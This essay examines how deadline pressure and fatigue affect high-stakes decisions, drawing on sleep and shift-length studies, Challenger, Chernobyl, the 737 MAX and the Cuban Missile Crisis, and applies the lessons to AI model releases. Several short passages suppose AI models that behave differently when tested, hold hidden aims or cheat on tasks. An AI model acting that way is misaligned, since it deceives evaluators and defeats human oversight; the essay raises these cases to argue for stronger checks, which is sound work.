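In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid had 40 volunteers do a hand-eye coordination task, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After 24 hours, the equivalent was about 0.10%. Someone who gets up at seven and works a 15-hour day will have been awake for 17 hours at midnight, about when they get home.

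Following a moving target on a screen is not much like judging an alignment result, though. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne used tasks closer to that kind of judgment in *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999). Ten people played a marketing game in which the situation kept changing, once with normal sleep and once during 36 hours without sleep. They also took a test of critical reasoning about written text.

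Lack of sleep had no measurable effect on the reasoning test. In the game, the sleepless players did worse after 32 hours, and their play eventually collapsed. They stuck to plans that had stopped working and had great difficulty seeing that the situation had changed.

This finding is worrying for crunch time, even though it comes from only ten people who had missed far more sleep in one go than most staff would. A tired researcher might spot the flaw in a paper's argument, feel reassured that they are thinking clearly, and then fail to change course when a new test undermines the safety plan. Waiting eight hours for people to sleep uses about 0.2% of a 4.8-month window, which is a small delay for most big decisions.

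### Does working longer get more done?

Some companies might accept more mistakes if long hours produced a lot more research. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel examined records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Over a 4.8-month window, or 21 weeks, those 14 extra hours a week would add up to about 290 hours per person for little extra output.

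Munitions workers did repetitive physical work with measurable output. Researchers can keep thinking about a problem in the shower, and an hour spent unblocking a stuck agent might save a whole night's computing, so the threshold for research could be higher than 49 hours. It could also be lower, because a worn-out researcher can approve a bad result that others then build on, while a worn-out munitions worker mostly makes fewer shells. Nobody seems to have measured the threshold at an AI company.

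### What happened when hospitals shortened shifts

Hospitals have tested different schedules on doctors in training, who make serious decisions and often work 80 hours a week. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, 2004) describes one of the best-known trials, which took place at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, first-year doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 days of patient care. When the hospital cut the longest shifts to about 16 hours, they made 100.

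Two much larger trials found little difference. FIRST (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to standard shift limits or to flexible rules that allowed longer shifts. About 9% of patients died or had serious complications under both. iCOMPARE (2019) ran a similar trial in 63 internal medicine programmes. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard ones. The difference between these changes was within the margin the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

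Neither result shows that exhaustion is harmless. Both trials capped the average week at 80 hours in both groups, so they mainly tested how to arrange the hours. In iCOMPARE, first-year doctors slept 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard rules, a difference of 11 minutes. The trials also measured different outcomes from the Boston study, in which Landrigan's team counted errors, including ones that did no harm. Many patients survive a trainee's mistake because a nurse or senior doctor catches it. A company whose researchers are the last check before a model's release can't count on someone else to catch their mistakes.

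In 2020 Landrigan's group found the opposite in ROSTERS, a trial in six children's intensive care units. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule with shorter shifts and 79 on the one with shifts of 24 hours or more. Results varied a lot by hospital. Doctors made more errors on the shorter-shift schedule at three hospitals, fewer at one and about the same number at two.

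Workload is the most likely explanation. Doctors looked after an average of 8.8 patients each on the shorter shifts, compared with 6.7 on the longer ones, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The adjustment can't prove what caused the errors, but the result is consistent with the Boston trial, where four first-year doctors shared the work of three when the shifts got shorter. Shorter shifts probably do help if there are enough people to work them.

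### Tired staff or more handovers

Shorter shifts also mean that people hand over their work more often, and some information gets lost each time. A simple model shows how the best shift length depends on this. Suppose a task needs somebody on duty around the clock. Tiredness adds errors at a rate that rises by k per hour for every hour of the shift, and each handover adds c errors. With shifts of L hours, the number of extra errors a day is

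12kL + 24c/L

The first term is the cost of tiredness and the second is the cost of handovers. The total is lowest when L = √(2c/k). With k set to 0.01, the model gives these results:

| Shift length | Extra errors a day if c = 0.5 | Extra errors a day if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 12 hours | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 16 hours | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 24 hours | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In a model with invented numbers, 24-hour shifts cause about a quarter more errors than 16-hour shifts if handovers are fairly reliable, but almost the same number if handovers are bad. Hospitals with equally tired doctors could therefore get different results from the same change of schedule. The model leaves out workload and tiredness carried over from earlier days, which would favour shorter shifts.

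Better handovers favor shorter shifts. Halving c, the loss from each handover, shortens the best shift by about 30%. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard handover procedure at nine hospitals, and medical errors fell by 23%, although the study had no separate control group.

Handovers are probably harder in alignment research than on a hospital ward, where each patient has a chart and usually a familiar illness. A researcher may have only a vague suspicion to pass on, such as that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, based on hundreds of transcripts the next person hasn't read. AI could summarise the transcripts, but the summary might leave out the odd detail that caused the suspicion.

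A small team can also do little to shorten anyone's hours. If four specialists cover a job around the clock, each works 42 hours a week. If one falls ill, the other three work 56 hours each, an increase of a third, which is about as much as patients per doctor rose in ROSTERS. If another leaves, the remaining two work 84 hours each, approaching the working weeks that people described to the BBC.

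Some people eventually leave. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who previously worked at OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that she was giving up her post because of long-term stress and ill health. She told colleagues that she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up demands, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has recruited excellent technical staff on less than private-sector pay. But the institute could hardly find and train a replacement partway through a crunch that lasts a few months.

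A company or institute can prepare for crunch time by making sure beforehand that at least two people know each important project well. Some research is lost early on, because the second person could have been working on something else. If somebody then falls ill, managers can drop the least important work instead of dividing all the work among the people who are left.

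## What did schedule pressure do at Challenger, Chernobyl and Boeing?

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, many contract workers at Kennedy Space Center were working 72 hours a week or more. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that fatigue had contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen during another shuttle's countdown three weeks before the accident. But schedule pressure can also change which risks well-rested people accept and whose doubts they take seriously. People often blame hurry for the Challenger, Chernobyl and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, all of which official investigators examined in detail.

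### Challenger's schedule and its damaged seals

NASA once planned to launch a shuttle every week. By 1985 it had lowered the target to 24 flights a year by 1990. The nine flights of 1985 already strained its staff and equipment, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, written after the Challenger accident, projected at most 14 flights a year, even with a replacement shuttle and better facilities.

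The shuttle's weak point was in its two booster rockets, which were made of stacked steel segments with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers expected that hot gas would never touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned one to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, kept flying the shuttle and worked out how much burning a ring could survive.

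By March 1984, engineers had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different kind of joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches. NASA responded with a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to justify holding a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, waived it for six flights in a row.

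In December 1985, NASA asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission that he did so because somebody had asked him to. NASA staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch, and Mulloy later called the closure an error. None of the paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews mentioned the O-rings.

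This gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal, because nothing has yet gone wrong, is called normalisation of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared it to Russian roulette. The safe return of all 24 earlier flights was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed 29% of the time.

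Flights also came too quickly for people to learn from them. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining the previous shuttle's boosters four days after the review and found more burned O-rings. That shuttle had launched with its booster joints at 58°F, one of the coldest launches up to then.

### The night before launch

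Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's planned launch time on January 28. The coldest previous launch was a year earlier, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past two of them and left black soot.

On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold, stiff rubber might not seal the joints in time, and recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might delay the flight until April.

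Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the conference resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

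Lund testified to the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't do that because they had no data from which to calculate the chance of failure. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that even a proof that every seal would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard about the engineers' objections, because Mulloy and his manager considered the matter settled at their level. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch. The pressure came from NASA's own flight rate and its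 commitments to customers.

### The flights missing from the chart

During the conference, people compared the seven earlier flights on which heat or gas had affected the rings between booster segments. These flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. People left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature. The Commission put them back in:

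| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a 0.5% chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

That calculation makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) avoided the problem by fitting a curve to the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% is uncertain, because no earlier shuttle had launched with joints within 20 degrees of 31°F.

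People's impression of the original chart may have depended on a single damaged ring. In *Challenger*, a teaching note that reprints the introduction to the statisticians' paper, Cherry asks whether people would have seen the pattern if the warmest flight with ring damage had had one damaged ring instead of two.

Thiokol's engineers may not have been able to make a complete chart that night. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, report that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures and failed. The evidence they did have was mixed. In a bench test, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But four full-size motors, fired on the ground at 47–50°F, had sealed properly.

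Boisjoly had an obvious interest in defending the engineers, but the Commission also found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had ever analysed the full flight history of the O-rings. They should have collected the temperature data months earlier, when no launch depended on it.

### Did the managers break the rules?

The Commission's report gave many readers the impression that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Vaughan (2004) describes how she began studying the accident as a case of misconduct but had to abandon that hypothesis in the 13th month, because the actions she had taken for violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that engineers and managers produced after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for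 parts all over the shuttle, because NASA assumed that some risk always remained.

According to Vaughan, managers and engineers had agreed for years that the seals were safe enough, and the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments. After each flight that damaged the seals, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and the next safe return made that judgment easier to repeat. The warnings rarely looked alarming when they arrived, because sometimes several flights without damage followed one with it, and sometimes the damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. By the time damage was frequent, the managers and engineers were used to it. Senior officials couldn't easily correct them, because a day of argument at the lowest level of review had shrunk to ten minutes and two pages by the time it reached the top.

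In this account, the schedule did harm by shaping what seemed normal. One manager told Vaughan about spending far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. NASA lost an expensive booster if a parachute failed, but burned O-rings had so far cost it very little.

Vaughan may understate the early opposition, though. She accuses the Commission of misrepresenting a 1977 memo by the NASA engineer Leon Ray. Ray had called the option of making "no change" to the joint unacceptable, rather than the joint itself. But the Commission's detailed account quotes him correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Even if everyone followed the rules, the officials who could have stopped the launch didn't hear about the dispute.

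The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the managers were reckless, NASA could replace them, but if they were doing what almost everyone there considered normal, their replacements would probably do the same. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after staff had grown used to pieces of foam hitting shuttles during launch, which looks like strong support for Vaughan. However, *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the official Columbia report's chapter on this history, so the report isn't independent confirmation.

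### Chernobyl: a test that ran nine hours late

On April 25, 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine began shutting down reactor 4 for maintenance. They planned to use the shutdown to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. Earlier tests had failed, and the next planned shutdown was probably more than a year away.

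At about 2 p.m., the grid controller in Kyiv asked the station to keep supplying electricity, and the staff could not continue the shutdown until after 11 p.m. The night shift took over around midnight with little preparation for the test. Half an hour later, the reactor's power fell to almost nothing. To raise it again, the operators pulled out most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. This got the power back up to 200 megawatts of heat, below the test plan's minimum of 700.

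The staff had good reason to cancel the test when the reactor failed to reach the planned power, but they went ahead. At 1:23 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. Two workers died within hours, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness in the following months. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely.

Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that August that the staff had mainly wanted to finish the test quickly. The agency's safety advisers, INSAG, relied on the Soviet account in their first report and mostly blamed the operators. They revised that judgment in INSAG-7 (1992), when they had better information. The reactor tended to gain power when its cooling water turned to steam, and its control rods could briefly add power as they started to enter the core. Soviet specialists had seen the rod problem at another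 plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned Chernobyl's operators.

INSAG also withdrew some of its accusations. For instance, it found that no rule had forbidden running the reactor at such low power. It still criticised the operators for departing from the test plan and leaving too few rods in the core, but it traced the accident to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including among reactor designers and regulators.

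The nine-hour delay explains why an unprepared crew ran the test in the middle of the night, but not why the button that was supposed to stop the reactor made things worse.

### Boeing: a new plane without new training

In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. In 2011, when American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, was about to place a huge order with Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. It told airlines that 737 pilots would not need simulator training to fly the new version, the 737 MAX. If they did need it, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane.

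The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had several warnings. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the plane was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. Boeing kept the design and later allowed MCAS to move the tail much further. It also got permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

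In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that December that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put production pressure first among five causes in its September 2020 investigation report. The others were bad technical assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Among employees doing these checks who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% reported possible undue pressure.

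The simulator promise gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. According to 2013 meeting notes that the committee obtained, Boeing staff worried that regulators might demand more certification work and training if Boeing described MCAS as a new function.

### What the schedules caused, and what they did not

The three schedules made existing dangers worse in different ways, so extra time would have helped some of the projects more than others.

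| Case | Existing danger | What the schedule changed | Probable effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Joints that could leak | NASA flew while looking for a fix, and launched in the cold | A much safer launch, with the same faulty joints |
| Chernobyl | A reactor that could surge at low power | The test fell to an unprepared night crew | A better chance that the crew would cancel, with the same faulty rods |
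| 737 MAX | Software that trusted one sensor | Boeing updated an old plane and developed it under pressure | Little, if Boeing still wanted to avoid simulator training |

The statisticians estimated that launching Challenger at 31°F instead of 60°F raised the risk from about 2% to about 13%, so most of the danger that morning came from the decision to launch in the cold. The other 2% came from the joint and would have been present even at 60°F. If NASA had launched 24 times a year at that temperature, it would have had a 38% chance each year of losing at least one shuttle. Most launches took place in warmer weather and were presumably safer.

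The effects of schedule pressure are harder to separate from those of financial pressure at Boeing. Airlines would have wanted a plane that needed no simulator training even if Boeing had taken longer to build it. A later deadline would not have removed the committee's other four causes either.

None of the three had an independent regulator with both the knowledge and the power to step in. NASA approved its own launches, the Soviet regulator was weak, and the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's employees. So people under pressure to finish also did much of the work of judging whether it was safe to continue.

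### Hurried projects that succeed

The people on the conference call looked only at damaged flights and missed the effect of temperature. Looking only at disasters can mislead people about hurry in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 risky projects include ten disasters, and that nine of those ten were in a hurry. The importance of hurry depends on the other 990:

| Hurried projects among the 990 successes | Failure rate if hurried | Failure rate if not |
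|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 800 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

In the first row, hurried projects fail about 34 times as often as unhurried ones, and in the second, about twice as often. Someone who studied only the ten disasters couldn't tell which row was right.

Hurried projects often succeed. In 1984, NASA planned and carried out the rescue of two stranded satellites within ten months, and it repaired another satellite at short notice the next year. The Commission called both missions resounding successes but warned that such efforts took people and money away from routine work. A project that succeeds in a hurry may therefore harm a later one.

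Airbus is the most useful comparison for Boeing. It took about five years to get from the launch of the A320neo to the first delivery, while Boeing took nearly six with the 737 MAX. The A320neo had engine trouble but no comparable crashes, so a short schedule can't be the whole explanation for what happened to the MAX. (Airbus also had an easier job, since its older jet had more room under the wings for large engines.)

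The three disasters are therefore better evidence of how hurry does harm than of how often it does. Experiments on time pressure give some independent reason to expect more mistakes, but they don't measure how often hurry harms real projects. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would end, with some measure of how rushed each one was.

### Who has to prove their case?

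The lesson that carries over best to AI is that the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released. Suppose one company releases a model unless its staff can show that a catastrophe is likely, and another releases a model only if its staff can show that the chance is below 1%. If the evidence puts the chance at 13%, the first company would release the model and the second would not.

Participants in the Challenger conference still disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted. Robison and colleagues quote one Thiokol engineer who thought the conference was much like an ordinary readiness review. But the boosters were certified only down to 40°F, so Robison and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could have thought Challenger was ready to fly without assuming it was safe unless someone proved otherwise.

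The rule matters most when the evidence is weak, and evidence about whether a model has hidden aims usually is. A researcher who has read a few odd transcripts is in much the same position as Boisjoly, who told NASA that he couldn't put a number on his concern and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". If the researcher has to prove that the model is dangerous, the company will nearly always go ahead.

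Requiring those who want to go ahead to prove that it's safe has a drawback too. Nobody can prove that a shuttle or an AI system is completely safe. If a company sets a standard that its models can't meet, staff will probably get used to waiving it. The company would do better to set a demanding standard that a good model could meet, and to report every exception and serious objection to whoever makes the final decision.

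Companies can also avoid NASA's mistake with the chart by keeping records of the tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose AI agents cheat in 2% of their tasks. Reviewers who read only those cases might find cheating on both short and long tasks and conclude that length makes no difference. If they also counted the honest attempts, they might find that agents cheat on 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. The company would then have reason to worry before giving its agents longer tasks. Without that comparison, it might get used to the 2% rate and then accept 4% as normal too.

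These cases differ from AI in other ways. An AI system with its own aims might behave well because it is being inspected, which an O-ring can't do. NASA could have made the launch safer just by waiting for a warmer day, but waiting makes a model safer only if people use the time to learn or fix something, and rivals may catch up in the meantime.

Mistakes in AI may also be harder to reverse. NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. An AI company can withdraw a model only if it still controls every copy. But if it wrongly stops a training run, it can usually save its progress and resume later, losing some of its lead. Stopping should therefore require much less evidence than continuing.

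## What does the Cuban Missile Crisis show about deciding against a deadline?

In October 1962, the US government had about a week before Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire. At first, most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites. He chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles without a war. The crisis became a standard example of good decision-making under pressure, but much of that reputation comes from accounts by the people who made the decisions.

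### Thirteen days

On Tuesday, October 16, intelligence officers showed Kennedy and his advisers U-2 spy plane photographs of the missile sites. Four official intelligence reports that year had advised him that the Soviet Union would not put such weapons in Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, recalled in a memoir that most of the group at the first meeting thought an air strike was the only possible course (Kennedy, *Thirteen Days*, 1969).

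Doing nothing was difficult, partly because Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers in October, as Bernstein quotes him in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

The public knew nothing about the crisis for six days. Kennedy kept giving his scheduled campaign speeches, and one night nine of his advisers squeezed into a single car with the driver because a line of limousines outside the White House would have raised suspicion.

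The group began discussing a blockade on the first afternoon. By Thursday night most members favoured it, but several changed their minds while explaining it to the president, and he sent them away to think again. He chose the blockade on Saturday and announced it on television on Monday, October 22.

The blockade began on Wednesday. Ships carrying missile equipment turned back, but work continued on the missiles already in Cuba. On Friday night a letter arrived from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The letter and an unofficial message passed through a journalist together suggested that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter, on Saturday morning, he demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

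The same day, a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. The group had agreed earlier in the week that if this happened, American planes would destroy an anti-aircraft site, provided the president gave permission. Nearly everyone now wanted to attack the next morning, but Kennedy refused. He publicly accepted the terms of the first letter, and that evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles in Turkey would soon be gone as well. Khrushchev agreed on Sunday, October 28.

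### Would a quicker decision have been an air strike?

In a television interview that December, President Kennedy said that he probably would not have chosen as prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours (*After Two Years*, The American Presidency Project, 1962). Robert Kennedy also believed that a decision in 24 hours would have been far riskier. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote about the likely alternative in the Christian Science Monitor after the release of some of Robert's papers (*Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*). According to Allison, Robert had no doubt that his brother would have ordered an air strike and then an invasion if he had been forced to choose within 48 hours.

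People whose slow decision turned out well have an obvious reason to praise slowness, but congressional leaders provide a rough comparison group. Kennedy told them about the missiles shortly before his speech, and many of them wanted an attack or an invasion. He noticed that they reacted much as his own advisers had on the first day, and he thought they would have come to support the blockade if they had also spent five days on the problem. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders were different people and didn't have to make the decision.

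During the extra days, Kennedy also learned that an air strike, which had seemed the obvious choice on Tuesday, could not do what its supporters wanted. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* records what his military advisers told him on Sunday, October 21. A strike could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles, and those were probably no more than 60% of the missiles on the island. Even a very successful first strike would therefore probably have destroyed no more than 54% of the total (90% of 60%). The advisers also expected a first strike to lead inevitably to an invasion.

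Not everyone changed their mind with more time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called for an attack in the first week and were still calling for one on October 27.

By then the original deadline had passed. In a report published by the National Security Archive (2013), which collects declassified documents, a Soviet commander stated that his division could fire from all 24 of its launchers that day. The deadline had mattered for the air strike, which became more dangerous as more missiles became ready. It mattered much less for a negotiated withdrawal, since Khrushchev could remove finished missiles as well as unfinished ones. Before hurrying to meet a deadline, a group can check which of its options the deadline affects.

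### The methods that get the credit

Robert Kennedy thought that time alone was not enough, and described several ways the group used it well. The president stayed away from some meetings because advisers tend to recommend what they think a president wants to hear. On another occasion, Robert agreed on a recommendation with a cabinet officer, who argued fervently for the opposite a few minutes later after working out which view the president preferred.

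On Friday, October 19, the advisers split into groups. One wrote a plan for the blockade, including its legal basis and when ships could use force. Another wrote a plan for an attack, including the targets and a message to discourage Khrushchev from retaliating. In the early afternoon they exchanged papers, criticised each other's plans and returned them for revision. Advisers who favoured an air strike had to explain what they would do after the first bombs fell.

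Kennedy also brought in people from outside the usual chain of command, including Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who argued strongly for an air strike, and Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense. Kennedy wanted to hear from specialists directly too, since information can change as it passes through layers of officials.

The psychologist Irving Janis drew a lesson about groups from this account. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used "groupthink" to describe members of a close-knit group caring more about agreeing than about examining the alternatives. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Cuban exiles backed by the United States tried to overthrow Fidel Castro and lost within three days. Many of the same advisers took part in both decisions, so Janis argued that the difference was in how they worked together. The president said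 in the December interview that his advisers had been unanimous in 1961 and that they had been wrong.

That compares two cases, which differed in more than their discussion methods. By October 1962, Kennedy had another 18 months' experience and had learned to distrust confident advice. The danger of nuclear war was also much more obvious. Any of these differences might have made the group more careful, even without the competing papers.

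The blockade gave the Soviets time. Kennedy explained that it started at a minimum level so that he could do more if it failed. The Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported that his advisers expected to have to sink a Soviet ship within hours, and that he was determined to give Khrushchev time to think before that happened. The navy let a Soviet tanker through, and the first ship it boarded was not Soviet.

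### What the tapes contradict

Kennedy secretly recorded the White House meetings of his advisory group, ExComm. Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the group to hear the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he calls the account of the meetings in *Thirteen Days* largely fictional.

Robert Kennedy presented himself as an early supporter of the blockade, but on the first day he argued for an invasion. He reasoned that Khrushchev could send more missiles a few months after a successful air strike, according to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007). He also wrote that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else, which Stern says is completely untrue.

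The most important correction concerns the missiles in Turkey. *Thirteen Days* credits Robert Kennedy with the idea of answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second, and denies that the two sides made a trade. Stern argues that this story hid the real bargain. On the tapes, the president resists almost unanimous pressure from his advisers to reject the trade. He then accepted it in secret.

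After 11 days of argument, the group was nearly unanimous, as it had been before the Bay of Pigs, but this time the president overruled it. This is a problem for Janis's account, which he wrote decades before the public could hear the tapes. A company could copy all the group's methods and still decide badly if its leader went along with the majority.

The White House tapes also have limits. They can't show how well the advisers' exchange of papers worked, because it took place at the State Department, away from the president's recording system. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the recordings for their candour, because only the president and possibly his brother knew about them. The president's own words may therefore be a little less candid than everyone else's.

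### What nobody in the room knew

American officials assumed that the long-range missiles had nuclear warheads. They did not know that Cuba also held 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for short-range use against an invading force. The 2013 documents from the National Security Archive list 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six bombs for aircraft. Reconnaissance planes photographed one of the rocket launchers on October 25, but analysts discounted the possibility of nuclear warheads. They mistook the cruise missiles for a non-nuclear coastal defence weapon.

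On October 27, the day the Joint Chiefs recommended an invasion, Soviet troops moved some of those cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, according to the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo Naval Base* (2008).

It is still unclear whether Soviet commanders would have used these weapons. They could physically fire them without codes from Moscow. A draft order would have let them do so during an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. Some later said they had received the same permission orally. On October 27, Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its approval, though a commander under bombardment might not have obeyed.

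Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense in 1962, learned about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba at a conference in Havana 30 years later. Another week of discussion would probably not have uncovered them. The blockade was safer than an invasion for a reason none of its supporters knew. This is a good argument for preferring a limited first step when people may have missed something important.

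### Accidents and luck

The blockade also created new dangers. As part of it, American warships hunted Soviet submarines, four of which each carried a nuclear torpedo. On October 27 one of them, B-59, had to surface at night to charge its batteries. Aircraft flew just above it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructed what happened next from the recollections of Soviet sailors. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had started and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

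The details of the exchange are uncertain. The 2022 account relies heavily on men who did not witness it, and Arkhipov avoided the word "nuclear" when he spoke about the incident in 1997. In a popular version, three officers vote on whether to fire and Arkhipov casts the decisive no, but the 2022 account doesn't include a vote.

In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Martin Sherwin (2020) argues that luck helped to end the crisis peacefully. His most dramatic example is the submarine B-59, and he points out that Arkhipov was aboard by chance. Acheson also attributed the outcome to luck.

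In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for similar dangers inside the US armed forces. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), he describes a long-range missile test that the air force launched from California at 4 a.m. on October 26. Officers had scheduled the test before the crisis, and nobody had cancelled it. Nearby missiles were being fitted with nuclear warheads, and leaders in Washington did not know about the launch.

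Phillips lists other cases, many of them from Sagan's book, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*. On the night of October 25, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and the pilots believed that a world war had begun. Somebody drove a car towards the runway and signalled them to stop.

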